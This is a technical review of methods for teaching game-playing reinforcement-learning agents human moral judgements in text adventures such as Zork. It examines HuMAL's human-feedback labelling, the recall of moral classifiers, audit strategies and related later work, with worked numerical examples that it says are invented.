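In the scene below, taken from the game, the agent breaks into a house, which earns it 10 points, and takes a sword and a lantern. Ammanabrolu and colleagues use this scene to show a reward that conflicts with morality. The penalty of 10 and the threshold of 0.39 come from CMPS. Apart from these and the 10 points, the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that after 2,000 steps the buffer holds three trajectories:

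1. The agent enters the house, takes the lantern, climbs down through the trapdoor and attacks a troll. It scores 40 points in 70 steps.
2. The agent enters the house and wanders about. It scores 10 points in 25 steps.
3. The agent does much the same as in the second run but takes 40 steps.

Together they contain 135 samples. Suppose the prior forwards every sample with a score above 0.2, which leaves five. Three of these are the same entry through the same window with the same text on the screen. The hash removes two of the three, so the person answers three questions.

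The person thinks that breaking in is slightly wrong, that taking a lantern nobody is using is fine, and that attacking the troll is seriously wrong.

| Action | Prior's score before | Rating | y | k | Prior's score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter house | 0.25 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Take lantern | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Attack troll | 0.80 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

Play then resumes with the retrained prior. In each place, let the agent have one alternative, walking away, with a Q-value of 3.

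| Action | Q-value | After the penalty, old prior | After the penalty, new prior | Chance of choosing it, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter house | 16 | 16 | 6 | nearly 100% → 95% |
| Take lantern | 8.1 | −1.9 | 8.1 | 0.7% → 99.4% |
| Attack troll | 12 | 2 | 2 | 27% → 27% |

The ratings leave the Q-values themselves alone. They change only the penalties, and through them which actions the agent tries next.

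The neutral rating has by far the largest effect, because it contradicts the prior and moves the score below the threshold. This removes the penalty, and the agent takes the lantern almost every time. The harshest rating changes nothing, because the troll's score was already above the threshold. The agent still attacks in about a quarter of its encounters, and would stop only if the penalty were larger or the attack less rewarding. The mild rating adds a new penalty, but entering the house is worth so much that the agent nearly always goes in anyway.

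The generator has changed as well. It now proposes taking the lantern and entering the house more often, though the update toward entering the house was half as strong. It proposes attacking the troll as often as before, so someone observing the agent's behaviour after this round might well wonder whether the complaint about the troll had any effect.

The lantern example also shows why it makes sense to ask people about the highest-scoring trajectories. Under the old prior, the agent took the lantern only 0.7% of the time it had the chance. But if eight copies of the game each run for 2,000 steps, they complete 160 episodes of 100 steps. With one chance per episode, the probability that the agent takes the lantern at least once is about two in three. An episode with the lantern scores higher than the others, so it goes to the top of the buffer and the person sees it. Sampling moves at random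 would probably have missed it. The buffer is good at finding actions that the prior forbids and the game rewards, which is where a person's opinion makes the most difference.

### Can the agent take over?

Shi argues that as the agent improves, the trajectories stored in its buffer come closer to the game's walkthrough and so become more consistent with one another. The agent can then "gradually take over from the human collaborators", and morality learning continues on the trajectories already stored.

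The algorithm contains no rule for this takeover. Shi's pseudocode provides samples to a person in every round, without measuring how similar the trajectories have become or setting a point at which the questions stop. Takeover could still result from the hash. If new runs repeat old ones, the person has already labelled their samples and there is little left to ask. On this reading, the agent runs out of new situations and the person's old answers continue to apply, so the agent never labels anything in the person's place.

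Understood this way, takeover is a sensible way to reduce human feedback, but trajectories can be consistent with one another without matching anyone's values. If every stored run steals the lantern and attacks the troll, the buffer is fully consistent, yet the person in the example still objects to part of that behavior. The questions stop because the person has answered them, whatever the answers were.

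Nor would closeness to the walkthrough be reassuring. Hendrycks and colleagues report that a full walkthrough has an average immorality score of 22.76 across their 25 games. Starting a fifth of the way in lowers this to 17.96, so the first fifth alone contributes 4.80. CALM, starting from the beginning, scores 3.47, and CMPS 2.06. An agent that learned to reproduce the opening of the walkthrough perfectly would therefore do more harm per episode than either of them. In *Zork1* the walkthrough's score, averaged over the five starting places, is 34.00, against 4.32 for CMPS. (Shi's table gives 37.60, which is the figure for *Zork II*.)

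However, the experts wrote the walkthroughs to avoid unnecessary immoral actions, and a walkthrough does much less harm than CALM per percentage point of progress. HuMAL's buffer also favors shorter runs, so a theft that gains nothing counts against a run by adding a step. Convergence should therefore remove immoral actions that gain nothing. The ones that remain gain the agent something, and people may well disagree about whether a lantern or a treasure justifies them.

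The agents also fall far short of a full walkthrough. Shi says the one for *Zork1* takes 396 steps, but an episode ends after 100. The four agents she trained personally all finished with less than 10% of the game's points. When their trajectories grow alike, the similarity covers only a short opening stretch of the game. It arises partly because HuMAL trains the generator on samples from the buffer, which makes later runs resemble earlier ones. An agent stuck on a mediocre route would be as consistent as one that had found the best route.

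In reply to the worry about values, Shi concedes that too little feedback may leave the agent misaligned, but she argues that the buffer "becomes more consistent with human values" as the agent improves. By the time questions become less frequent, earlier ratings have already changed the prior and the generator. The agent has been corrected over many rounds before it produces the late trajectories, so what it stores should reflect the person's views as well as the game's rewards.

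This partly answers the objection. The agent recorded in round 15 differs from the one recorded in round 2, and if the person has condemned an action in between, the later agent should take it less often. If the game has an honest route that scores as well as the dishonest one, the agent will tend to find the honest route and fill the buffer with runs that follow it.

But ratings affect the buffer only by changing how the agent behaves. The ranking doesn't use them and ignores morality, as MorAL's does, so a peaceful run worth 30 points still ranks below the old run that attacked the troll and earned 40. The reply works for wrongs that the agent can avoid without losing points. When the wrong itself earns the points, the buffer keeps selecting for it, however often the person has objected. Subtracting something in the ranking for each negative rating would make the reply much stronger, and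 it would need no additional labels because the person has already given the ratings.

The reply also assumes that the early ratings cover what the agent meets later. If a better agent gets through a door that the earlier one never opened, it faces choices nobody has rated. HuMAL handles this well as long as it keeps requesting ratings, because new rooms produce samples with new hashes. It would go wrong if someone stopped collecting human feedback because the trajectories were similar.

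One could check the reply by measuring the share of negative ratings in each round. If the buffer grows closer to the person's values, that share should fall as training goes on, particularly among newly stored samples. Shi reports label counts as averages over the whole run, which can't show such a trend.

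## HuMAL: what the experiments show about labels saved

Shi tested HuMAL in two studies. The first used the benchmark's annotations in place of a person's ratings and compared HuMAL with earlier agents, but Shi didn't report how many labels HuMAL used. In the second, four people did the rating, and Shi counted their labels but trained no other kind of agent for comparison. So neither study shows both how much better HuMAL behaves than earlier agents and how many labels it takes.

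### Simulated feedback in ten games

The first study used ten of the Jiminy Cricket games, each from the usual five starting points, which makes 50 environments. Shi trained the agents for 40,000 steps on eight parallel copies of the game. The results are averages over the last 50 episodes of training.

| Agent | Immorality score | Completion (%) | Relative immorality |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMRS | 2.10 | 5.78 | 0.36 |
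| CMPS | 1.75 | 6.10 | 0.29 |
| HuMAL with reward shaping | 1.30 | 6.63 | 0.20 |
| HuMAL with policy shaping | 1.01 | 6.75 | 0.15 |
| CMPS (Oracle) | 0.20 | 5.97 | 0.03 |

HuMAL with policy shaping lowers immorality by 42% compared with CMPS, from 1.75 to 1.01, according to the table. Shi gives the reduction as 73%, apparently after dividing the difference of 0.74 by HuMAL's score instead of CMPS's.

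A 42% reduction is still large, and it is much more consistent than MorAL's. HuMAL scores lower than CMPS in all ten games, by from 14% in *Suspect* to 63% in *Sorcerer*. *Zork1* contributes a third of the total difference, but without it the reduction would still be 38%. The improvement in completion is less convincing. HuMAL gets further than CMPS in seven games, and 77% of the total gain comes from *Zork3*.

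The Oracle has the correct verdict on every option it considers, so it is the closest in the table to an agent that gets a label for every action. Its immorality score is 1.55 points lower than that of CMPS. HuMAL's score is 0.74 points lower than that of CMPS, about half the Oracle's reduction, and HuMAL completes slightly more of the games than the Oracle.

The comparison with CMPS may not be quite fair, because HuMAL may have had more than twice as much training as the agents it beat. Shi probably took the baseline results from the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, who ran *Zork1* for 15,000 steps, instead of training those agents again. Eight of the ten games also appear in Shi's MorAL study, and their CMPS immorality scores are identical in both studies, although Shi gives 50,000 training steps for one and 40,000 for the other. The Oracle's completion in *Zork1*, 2.57%, is also exactly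 the figure that Hendrycks and colleagues published. Longer training could explain some of HuMAL's progress in the games, but it is a poor explanation for the drop in immorality, because agents that get further usually do more harm.

### What the labels change

Shi switched off the updates to the moral prior and to the action generator one at a time.

| What HuMAL updates | Immorality score | Completion (%) |
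|---|---|---|
| Prior and generator | 1.01 | 6.75 |
| Prior only | 0.98 | 5.90 |
| Generator only | 1.63 | 7.03 |
| Neither (CMPS) | 1.75 | 6.10 |

The first three rows are the most reliable evidence in the study. Shi had to train these agents herself, presumably all for the same number of steps, so any doubt about the baselines affects only the last row.

The full version of HuMAL updates both the prior and the generator. Compared with an agent that updates only the generator, it lowers immorality from 1.63 to 1.01, a drop of 38%, and lowers completion by 4%. Both fall in all ten games, so the better moral judgement consistently reduces completion slightly. Compared with an agent that updates only the prior, the full version raises completion by 14% and hardly changes immorality. Completion rises in every game, though *Zork3* accounts for 61% of the total gain.

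The labels therefore reduce immorality mainly through the prior, and the gain in completion comes from retraining the generator on the agent's best runs. It is unclear whether the generator needs labels for this, because Shi didn't test a version that retrains it on unlabelled trajectories while the prior learns from ratings. In a similar experiment with MorAL, unlabelled self-imitation raised immorality by 8%, whereas HuMAL's generator updates alone are associated with a 7% decrease. The ratings might explain the difference, but the MorAL variant also had no penalty for immoral actions, and Shi tested it on a different set of games.

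### Training and scoring on the same annotations

Shi trained HuMAL on some of the same annotations used to compute its immorality score, then tested it in the same games from the same starting points. Nearly any reasonable method would probably improve under those conditions. CMPS did not use these annotations, because its classifier was trained on everyday scenarios outside the games.

This objection isn't fatal, because HuMAL is meant to adapt to one rater in one environment, and testing that requires using the same rater for both purposes. The important measure is how much HuMAL improves for a given number of answers, which Shi doesn't report.

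HuMAL may also have received far more annotations in the simulated study than a person would supply. In the published algorithm, the person labels only the samples that the prior selects as morally significant. For the simulated study, however, Shi writes that HuMAL obtained the annotations of the samples in the buffer, and doesn't mention a selection. If HuMAL received annotations for the whole buffer, and the buffer was as large as MorAL's, up to 5,000 annotated samples were available at a time. The four participants in the human study labelled an average of 62 per round. A prior trained on every stored sample can also learn about harms that it would never have flagged for a person, so the 42% drop may overstate what HuMAL achieves with human raters.

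The simulated rater is also unusually easy to learn from. It always gives the same answer to the same question and applies one written guideline to everything, whereas real raters get tired and would be less consistent. The guideline also doesn't match most people's views very closely, since the crowdworkers Ammanabrolu and colleagues hired often disagreed with it. The study shows that HuMAL can learn a consistent set of values, but not how well it would learn the values of someone who answers inconsistently.

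### Four people and their agents

In the second study, Shi recruited four participants who lived in an English-speaking country and came from different cultural backgrounds. Each trained a separate agent on *Zork1* from the start of the game, with a rating session after every 2,000 steps. Afterwards, each participant judged all four agents. The immorality score was now the total severity of the actions that the participant considered wrong in an episode.

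| Agent | Completion (%) | Immorality, rated by its trainer | Immorality, rated by the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.72 | 0.97 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 9.85 | 1.17 | 2.01 |
| 3 | 9.72 | 1.04 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 9.74 | 1.13 | 1.93 |
| Average | 9.76 | 1.07 | 1.88 |

On average, participants gave their own agent a score 43% lower than the one it got from the other participants. Differences in how harshly people rate can't explain this gap, because each participant rated their own agent and three of other people's, so a harsh rater raises both averages by about the same amount.

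Four people and one game are too few to support Shi's claim of "compelling evidence" that the agents learned personal values. If each agent were equally likely to do better with its trainer or with the others, all four would do better with their trainers one time in sixteen. Shi also doesn't say whether the participants knew which agent was theirs, and someone who has spent hours correcting an agent might well judge it more favourably.

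Shi also compared each person's agent only with agents that somebody else had trained. The participants didn't rate a CMPS agent, or one trained on everybody's labels together. Without ratings for an agent trained on the pooled labels, we can't tell whether personal labels are worth the extra work. If that agent had scored 1.10 with all four people, personal training would have gained almost nothing, and they could have shared the work of labelling one agent. If it had scored 1.80, personal labels would clearly have been worth collecting.

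The four completion figures are nearly identical, at about 34 of the game's 350 points. Shi takes this as a sign that HuMAL can accommodate different values without losing progress. It could equally mean that all four agents earned the same points by much the same route and differed in what they did along the way. That would fit with how HuMAL works, since ratings can easily stop the agent from taking an immoral action that earns no points, but are less effective when the action does earn points.

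Shi's label count leaves out the ratings used for scoring. With 50 episodes of up to 100 steps for each of four agents, each participant had up to 20,000 actions to rate. At 10 seconds each, that would take up to 56 hours. Probably nobody rated them all, and Shi doesn't explain how participants chose which actions to rate. If the prior selected the actions, any harm it missed would be missing from the scores as well as from the training.

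### How large is the saving?

Training took an average of 1,048 labels across the four participants, in 17 rounds of about 62. Shi claims that HuMAL reduces the feedback needed "by several orders of magnitude" compared with rating every step. Several orders of magnitude should mean a factor of at least 1,000.

The true factor depends on whether the 40,000 training steps are the total for all eight copies of the game or the number in each. At 10 seconds per rating:

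| Who rates what | Ratings | Multiple of HuMAL's | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuMAL | 1,048 | 1 | 2.9 |
| Every step, 40,000 in total | 40,000 | 38 | 111 |
| Every step, 40,000 in each copy | 320,000 | 305 | 889 |
| All 30 candidate actions at every step, 40,000 in total | 1,200,000 | 1,145 | 3,333 |

HuMAL therefore reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of roughly 30 to 300. Only the last row reaches a factor of 1,000, and that row is for a person doing the Oracle's job, which involves more than giving the step-by-step feedback in Shi's comparison.

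A 38-fold saving still changes what is practical. A volunteer might agree to three hours of rating, and at the crowdworkers' rate of about $8 an hour it would cost $23 instead of $890. HuMAL reduces waiting much less than labelling, though, and the three hours would be spread out. At the speed Hendrycks and colleagues reported, 2,000 steps take about half an hour, so a participant would rate for ten minutes, wait for half an hour, and repeat this 17 times.

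### What produces the saving

Shi reports only the combined effect of the trajectory buffer, the prior's filter and the hash. If the buffer kept one step in five, the filter one sample in four and the hash one in two, the saving would be 40-fold, close to the reported figure. It would also be 40-fold if the buffer kept half the steps, the filter one sample in ten and the hash still one in two. Most of the saving would then come from the filter, and someone designing a new system could leave out the buffer and still get a 20-fold saving.

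Shi's ablation doesn't show how much each kind of selection contributes to the labels saved, because it switches off the parts of HuMAL that use the labels after they are collected. Measuring each contribution would require switching off the filter, or the hash, and counting the labels again. The immorality score would have to appear next to each count, because asking fewer questions isn't an improvement if the skipped ones were worth asking.

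The most useful missing comparison is with an agent trained on 1,048 samples drawn at random. HuMAL would very probably beat it, because most random samples show the agent walking about or opening things. If one step in 20 had moral significance (an invented figure), only about 52 of the samples would be useful. HuMAL might not beat an agent trained on 1,048 samples drawn at random from everything the prior flags, in both good and bad runs. The best trajectories contain the immoral actions that earn reward, which is a good reason to have people label them, but these trajectories resemble one another, and a wider selection might improve the prior more per label.

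There is even less evidence for takeover. If the agent needed people less as training went on, the number of labels per round should have started well above 62 and ended well below it, but Shi gives only the average. The number of rounds could be a clue, since 40,000 steps at intervals of 2,000 allow 20 rounds and the participants averaged 17. The last few rounds may have produced no new questions, which would support takeover, or the first few may have taken place before the buffer held enough trajectories, which would be unrelated to takeover. A plot of labels against rounds would show whether the number of labels fell, and Shi must have had the data to draw one.

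### Changing an agent's values without new ratings

HuMAL's labels are specific to one person, so a second user has to supply another thousand labels. In *Patronus*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, Sagar (2026) tries to avoid this repeated labelling with a system called MFT Patronus, which splits morality into five foundations and lets a user change how much each one counts. The foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and they come from Moral Foundations Theory, an account of moral judgement by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph. Each foundation has a virtue and a vice, such as care and harm, or fairness and cheating.

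The method is a form of policy shaping:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10 × Σ wᵢ (viceᵢ − virtueᵢ),

where vice and virtue are 0 or 1 for each foundation i, and the five weights wᵢ sum to 1. An action that shows a virtue gains value, which is something HuMAL's ratings can't achieve. To adapt the agent to somebody else's values, one changes five numbers and trains it again.

Sagar took the weights from the average questionnaire answers of Americans who described themselves as liberal, moderate or conservative. The liberal profile gives fairness a weight of 0.273, and the conservative profile gives it 0.198. In the lantern example, where theft has a Q-value of 8.1 and walking away has 3, the penalties are 2.73 and 1.98 if the theft counts only as cheating. The liberal agent would then steal with a probability of 91%, and the conservative agent 96%. CMPS, which applies the full penalty of 10, would lower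 the probability to 0.7%. When an action violates a single foundation, the profiles can therefore change the agent's behavior only a little, and by slightly different amounts.

MFT Patronus needs no person to rate actions during training, but it depends on a good deal of earlier labelling. It starts from moments that Hendrycks and colleagues spent six months annotating. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then assigned moral foundations to each moment from its description. It did this three times, and the majority answer was kept. The three runs agreed closely with each other, but agreement with a person was lower. Sagar checked 150 of the labels, accepted 106 (70.7%) and considered 29 entirely wrong.

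Sagar compared the agents on five games after 10,000 training steps. With equal weights, MFT Patronus completed 6.29% of the games on average, against 6.55% for CALM and 5.00% for CMPS. It accumulated 0.03 units of vice for each percentage point of completion, against 0.09 for CALM and 0.10 for CMPS. Its much higher virtue score was due to a labelling error in *Enchanter*. The game stops the player from entering dangerous places and prints a warning, which the language model labelled as care on the player's part, so the agent gained virtue for walking towards quicksand. Without that game, the advantage in virtue almost disappears, but the agent's vice is still about a third of that of the other two.

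The labels that shaped the agent also produced its score, as in Shi's simulated study. The Oracle would be the natural comparison because it also uses verdicts on the annotated moments, but Sagar included neither it nor HuMAL.

The political profiles had a small effect. The liberal agent accumulated 0.79 units of harm, the moderate one 0.83 and the conservative one 0.88, which is the order their weights on care would predict. The order didn't hold for cheating. About two thirds of all the labels in these games concern care or harm. Loyalty, authority and sanctity, counted with their vices, together account for only 17%, so three of the five weights rarely apply. Shi's participants looked at what their agents did and preferred their own agents to other people's. No liberals or conservatives judged the agents with political profiles, so there is no comparable evidence yet that five weights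 can capture what a person wants.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) also aims at adjustable values, but without retraining the agent for each change. It uses MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games with annotated ethical decisions. The agent first learns to maximise its reward. Separate classifiers then classify its options by particular ethical attributes, and the results alter its choices during play. The classifiers still need labelled examples, and as with MFT Patronus, the user can adjust only attributes that somebody has already labelled.

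### More information from each answer

No independent group appears to have repeated Shi's experiments. The closest later work shares a co-author, Yali Du, with HuMAL, but uses a different task and a different kind of feedback. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) teach an agent to drive a simulated racing car. Their method, DROPJ, first learns to imitate the driving environment from recorded drives. A person then drives in this imitation for a few minutes, free to crash as often as they like. The method cuts these drives into short clips and shows them in pairs to the person, who says which clip is better and whether safety was the reason.

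Because the person produces all the material at once, there is no need to wait for the agent to improve before asking the questions. Kazantzidis and colleagues criticise earlier methods for making people answer questions over many rounds of retraining, and HuMAL, with its 17 rounds, has the same drawback.

The reason given for each choice makes the answer more informative. Let p be the probability, according to the reward model, that the person prefers the first clip. Training lowers

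L = −μ log p − (1 − μ) log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = μ. In their example, μ is 0.75 if the person simply likes the first clip better and 1 if they chose it because the second was unsafe. The model computes p from the difference between the clips' total rewards, so a plain preference pushes that difference towards log 3, or about 1.1, and no further. A preference based on safety keeps pushing it up. In experiments with real users, these reasons made the deployed agent safer, sometimes at a cost to its performance or to other aspects of safety.

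HuMAL could use the same idea without asking participants any more questions. They already rate mild wrongs −1 and serious ones −2, but the prior learns the same thing from both ratings. Setting y to 0.75 for a mild wrong and 1 for a serious one would let the prior learn the difference, although the agent would act on it only if the penalty also grew with the prior's score.

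## What a moral classifier fails to send to people

In HuMAL, the moral prior selects which samples from the buffer a person rates. A false alarm wastes one label on a harmless action, such as opening a window. If the prior misses an action that the person would have condemned, nobody rates it, so the agent can keep repeating it for as long as it helps to score points.

Precision is the share of flagged samples that are morally significant, and recall is the share of significant samples that the filter flags. If a filter flags 100 samples, of which 20 are significant, and misses another 30 significant ones, its precision is 20% and its recall is 20 / 50 = 40%.

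The person's ratings can be used to estimate the classifier's precision, because false alarms get neutral ratings, but not its recall, because the samples it misses never reach anyone. To the person, a classifier with poor recall is therefore hard to tell apart from a well-behaved agent, since in both cases they see little to object to.

Retraining may not fix this, because the prior learns only from samples it flagged, so the score of a missed action can change only through ratings of similar actions. Sometimes that will help, as when a person condemns stabbing a guard and the score for stabbing a troll rises too. But if most flagged samples are false alarms, most of the training labels will be "not immoral" and will lower scores, possibly including those of harms the prior already misses.

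### What the prior learned from ETHICS

The usual prior is RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model trained on the commonsense part of the ETHICS dataset to make moral judgements. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected about 21,000 short first-person stories for this part in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. The model predicts whether the narrator clearly should not have done what the story describes.

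Crowdworkers wrote roughly half of the stories, in pairs. Each pair has one story with a clearly wrong action and one with a similar action that isn't clearly wrong. In one pair, the narrator paints a room red, using Alex's favourite paint in one story and Alex's blood in the other. The rest of the stories come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers kept only clear cases. A crowdworker's story needed agreement from at least four of five other workers, and a Reddit post needed at least 100 votes with 95% agreement.

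RoBERTa-large classified 90.4% of the ordinary test stories correctly and 63.4% of the hard ones, where guessing would get 50%. The hard set consists of the stories on which two smaller models did worst, and one of those models was a compressed version of RoBERTa. Because the hard stories were selected this way, 90.4% is probably closer to RoBERTa-large's accuracy on a new everyday story.

A classifier with 90.4% accuracy on ETHICS would raise a larger share of false alarms in a game. About half of the ETHICS stories describe something wrong, but most actions in a text adventure are harmless. Suppose 50 of 1,000 samples were harmful, and the classifier was right about 90.4% of the harmful samples and 90.4% of the harmless ones. It would flag 45 harmful samples and 91 harmless ones, so two thirds of the questions sent to people would be false alarms.

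ETHICS is also an odd starting point for a personal agent because it leaves out the disputed stories. A prior trained on it learns from cases where nearly everyone agrees, which are the cases where a personal label adds least.

Small changes in wording can also move the score. In the ETHICS paper, Hendrycks and colleagues gave a smaller model, BERT-base, a story in which the narrator tells a woman to get sterilised "to improve the gene pool". The model's probability of clear wrongdoing was 37% if the narrator "advised" her and 63% if he "commanded" her. In a similar story, changing the name Lauren to Ruth lowered the probability from 55% to 46%. When a filter has a fixed cut-off, differences like these can determine whether a person sees the sample.

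### The same classifier on game text

For the Jiminy Cricket benchmark, Hendrycks and colleagues tested the classifier on 100 commands that CALM generated at each step of the expert walkthroughs. They used the game's annotations to find the immoral ones. As in CMPS, the classifier's input was the command alone. It reached an AUROC of 72.5%, which is the probability that a randomly chosen immoral command gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring would give 50%.

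The threshold of 0.39 was chosen so that the classifier would flag 10% of the harmless commands. The AUROC doesn't determine how many of the harmful ones it flags there. If the scores of harmful and harmless commands followed two bell curves of equal width, a classifier with an AUROC of 72.5% would flag about 33% of the harmful commands. This is a rough estimate, but it isn't implausible, since CMPS, which penalises every command above this threshold, lowered immorality by 39%.

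A single recall figure also counts a missed lie the same as a missed murder. Hendrycks and colleagues tried a second classifier, trained on the part of ETHICS that ranks situations by how pleasant they are. It was worse overall, with an AUROC of 59.4%, and agents using it had an immorality score of 2.44, against 1.90 for CMPS. But their score for the most serious harms, such as killing, was lower, at 0.040 against 0.054 for CMPS. That is a reduction of 26%, although the paper gives 34%. Both scores are tiny, so the difference may be noise. Still, sending people whatever either classifier flags could catch serious harms that one of them would miss.

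*NLP and reinforcement learning to generate morally aligned text* (De Leeuw, 2023), a bachelor's project at TU Delft, directly measured how often a different kind of filter misses moral content. It tested MoralStrength, a list of about 1,000 words with moral ratings. In the murder mystery *Suspect*, MoralStrength detected something moral in only 31.6% of the sentences describing annotated moments. It missed "You slap someone. They slap you back." because "slap" isn't on the list.

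The misses were also uneven across moral foundations. Five students who labelled the same sentences found fairness or cheating in 28.2% of them, while MoralStrength detected it in 0.8%. For respect for authority or its opposite, the figures were 48.7% and 1.7%. MoralStrength did better on care or harm, detecting it in 22.2% of sentences against the students' 62.4%. A person who rated only what this filter sent would see some of the violence but hardly any of the cheating. RoBERTa doesn't use a word list, so its misses will be different, but they could be just as uneven.

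### Counting the misses in 1,000 samples

Suppose the buffer yields 1,000 samples, of which 50 are morally significant and, for simplicity, all harmful. The games are similar, since De Leeuw counts 3,705 annotated bad actions in them and 188 good ones. A high threshold flags 95 of the 950 harmless samples (10%) and 17 of the 50 harmful ones. A low threshold flags 285 harmless samples (30%) and 31 harmful ones. These numbers are assumed, but they fit the bell-curve estimate above.

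The table also includes a random audit, in which the person rates 5% of the samples the filter did *not* flag. The numbers of harms found in the audit and the random draw are expected values.

| What the person rates | Labels | Harms found | Harms missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 samples drawn at random | 112 | 5.6 | 44.4 | 5% | 11% |
| High threshold | 112 | 17 | 33 | 15% | 34% |
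| High threshold and audit | 156 | 18.7 | 31.3 | 12% | 37% |
| Low threshold | 316 | 31 | 19 | 10% | 62% |
| Low threshold and audit | 350 | 32 | 18 | 9% | 64% |
| Everything | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 5% | 100% |

The first two rows support filtering. Even this mediocre classifier finds three times as many harms as a random draw for the same 112 labels, which take about 19 minutes at 10 seconds each. The advantage may matter more in the real games, because harmful actions are probably rarer there than one in 20. CALM's average immorality score is 3.13 per episode of up to 100 actions, and every harmful action adds at least 1, so CALM harms others at most about three times per episode on average. If three actions in 100 were harmful, a person who rated every action would use 97% of the labels on harmless ones.

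Lowering the threshold soon brings little benefit. Going from the high threshold to the low one requires 204 more labels and finds 14 more harms, or one for every 15 labels. Labeling samples drawn at random from the whole set would find one for every 20.

The audit at first seems an even less efficient use of labels, because with the high threshold it takes 44 labels to find fewer than two of the 33 missed harms. Under the bell-curve assumption, using those 44 labels to lower the threshold slightly would find about four.

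However, only the audit can show how much the filter misses. Each harm it finds represents about 20 in the unflagged samples. One round is too small to rely on, since there is nearly a one in five chance that the audit finds nothing. Over 17 rounds of this size, though, the audit could distinguish a poor filter from a decent one, because it would find about 28 harms if recall stayed at 34% and only eight or nine if recall were 80%.

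The audit also provides the prior with labels for cases it would never have sent to people. Because the loss is largest for confident mistakes, a few audit labels can correct the prior more than many labels that confirm its predictions.

An audit is more likely to catch a harmful action that the agent repeats than one it takes once. If the agent repeats a harmful action in 20 of the unflagged samples, a 5% audit has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a 95% chance after three such rounds. These chances depend on the audit drawing its samples before the hash removes repeats. If all 20 are identical, the hash leaves one, and the audit has a 5% chance of including it each round.

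### Searching for confident errors

A random audit spreads its labels evenly, though the misses may be concentrated in a few places. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) developed a more directed search. They use a distinction they credit to a 2015 paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost. Known unknowns are samples the model gets wrong when it is unsure, and unknown unknowns are samples it gets wrong when it is confident. Active learning usually asks people about the samples on which the model is least sure, so it can find known unknowns but will miss unknown unknowns.

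In their example, someone trains an image classifier on black dogs and on white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier may learn to rely on colour alone. It will then label every white dog as a cat with high confidence, because the training data differ from the cases that come later. The moral prior has a similar mismatch, since it learned from full sentences in which the wrongdoing is obvious but has to judge commands like "take lantern".

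Their method treats the classifier as a black box and searches among the samples it has confidently put in one class. For a moral filter, that class would be the actions scored as harmless. The method first divides these samples into groups with similar features and similar confidence scores, and gives each group a short description. It then labels one sample from each group. After that it repeatedly picks the group with the highest value of

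ū + √(2 log N / n),

where ū is the average payoff from the group so far, n is the number of labels spent on it and N is the total number spent. The payoff is 1 for a confident error and 0 otherwise, minus a charge for the cost of the label. The second term favours groups that people have hardly looked at. (The full version also gives older answers less weight, because each error found leaves fewer in the group.)

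Suppose people have rated 50 unflagged game samples, and ignore the cost of labels. Ten of the samples were commands to take something from an occupied room, and three of these were harmful, which gives a value of 0.30 + 0.88 = 1.18. Another four were commands to talk to someone, all harmless, which gives 0 + 1.40 = 1.40. The next label goes to the talking group, because four labels are too few to rule it out. If people keep finding no harm in that group, its value drops and the search returns to commands to take things.

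The second term is much larger than the first in both groups, so with 44 labels the search would behave much like an audit spread evenly over the groups. It would begin to outperform such an audit only as answers from several rounds accumulated.

Lakkaraju and colleagues also assume that the errors cluster and that the available features can distinguish the clusters. De Leeuw's results suggest that the first assumption can hold for moral filters, since the word list missed nearly all the cheating. The second is less certain in a text adventure. HuMAL's samples include the current and previous observations, so a search could group them by what the room contains. But if the game mentioned a lantern's owner ten moves earlier, nothing in the sample would distinguish stealing the lantern from tidying it away. Lakkaraju and colleagues' tests covered sentiment, subjectivity and images, not moral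 judgements.

### Would a newer model miss less?

Language models have improved a lot since RoBERTa. *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2023) found that GPT-4 answered 86% of the hard commonsense questions correctly, compared with RoBERTa's 63.4%. But the paper tested GPT-4 on only about 50 questions, and part of the gap may exist because the hard set consists of questions that small relatives of RoBERTa got wrong. RoBERTa scored 27 points lower on the hard test than on the ordinary one, while GPT-3, a different type of model, scored only seven points lower.

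The wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal. GPT-4 judged 95% of the short stories correctly when asked whether the narrator's actions were acceptable, but 78% when asked whether the narrator did the right thing. On the long Reddit stories, apparently with the worse of two prompts, it correctly judged 80% of the authors readers had cleared but only 50% of those they had blamed, which would have been its recall as a filter.

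GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones would probably score higher on ETHICS. But a higher score would not show how much they miss, because every ETHICS story was written or selected to contain a clear moral question. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models for *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They argue that nearly the whole field has this problem, since almost all of the papers give the model a case in which the morally relevant facts already stand out. They say this amounts to "doing 99% of the work on behalf of the model".

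Only one of the reviewed papers, the Jiminy Cricket paper, gives models a raw stream of information and leaves them to pick out what matters. A third test whether models can weigh the relevant features of a case, but that's a different skill from noticing that a moral question has come up somewhere in 100 moves of opening doors and reading leaflets. Only three test whether a model can tell that it needs more information before judging.

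The survey shows that researchers have hardly tested whether current models notice what is morally relevant, not that the models are bad at it. The recall of a filter built on a modern model is therefore unknown until somebody measures it on the agent's own trajectories. Snoswell and colleagues recommend much the same test, in which a language model reads an agent's unedited record of actions and has to find the morally relevant parts. Anyone who replaced HuMAL's prior with a newer model could run that test with the audit labels.

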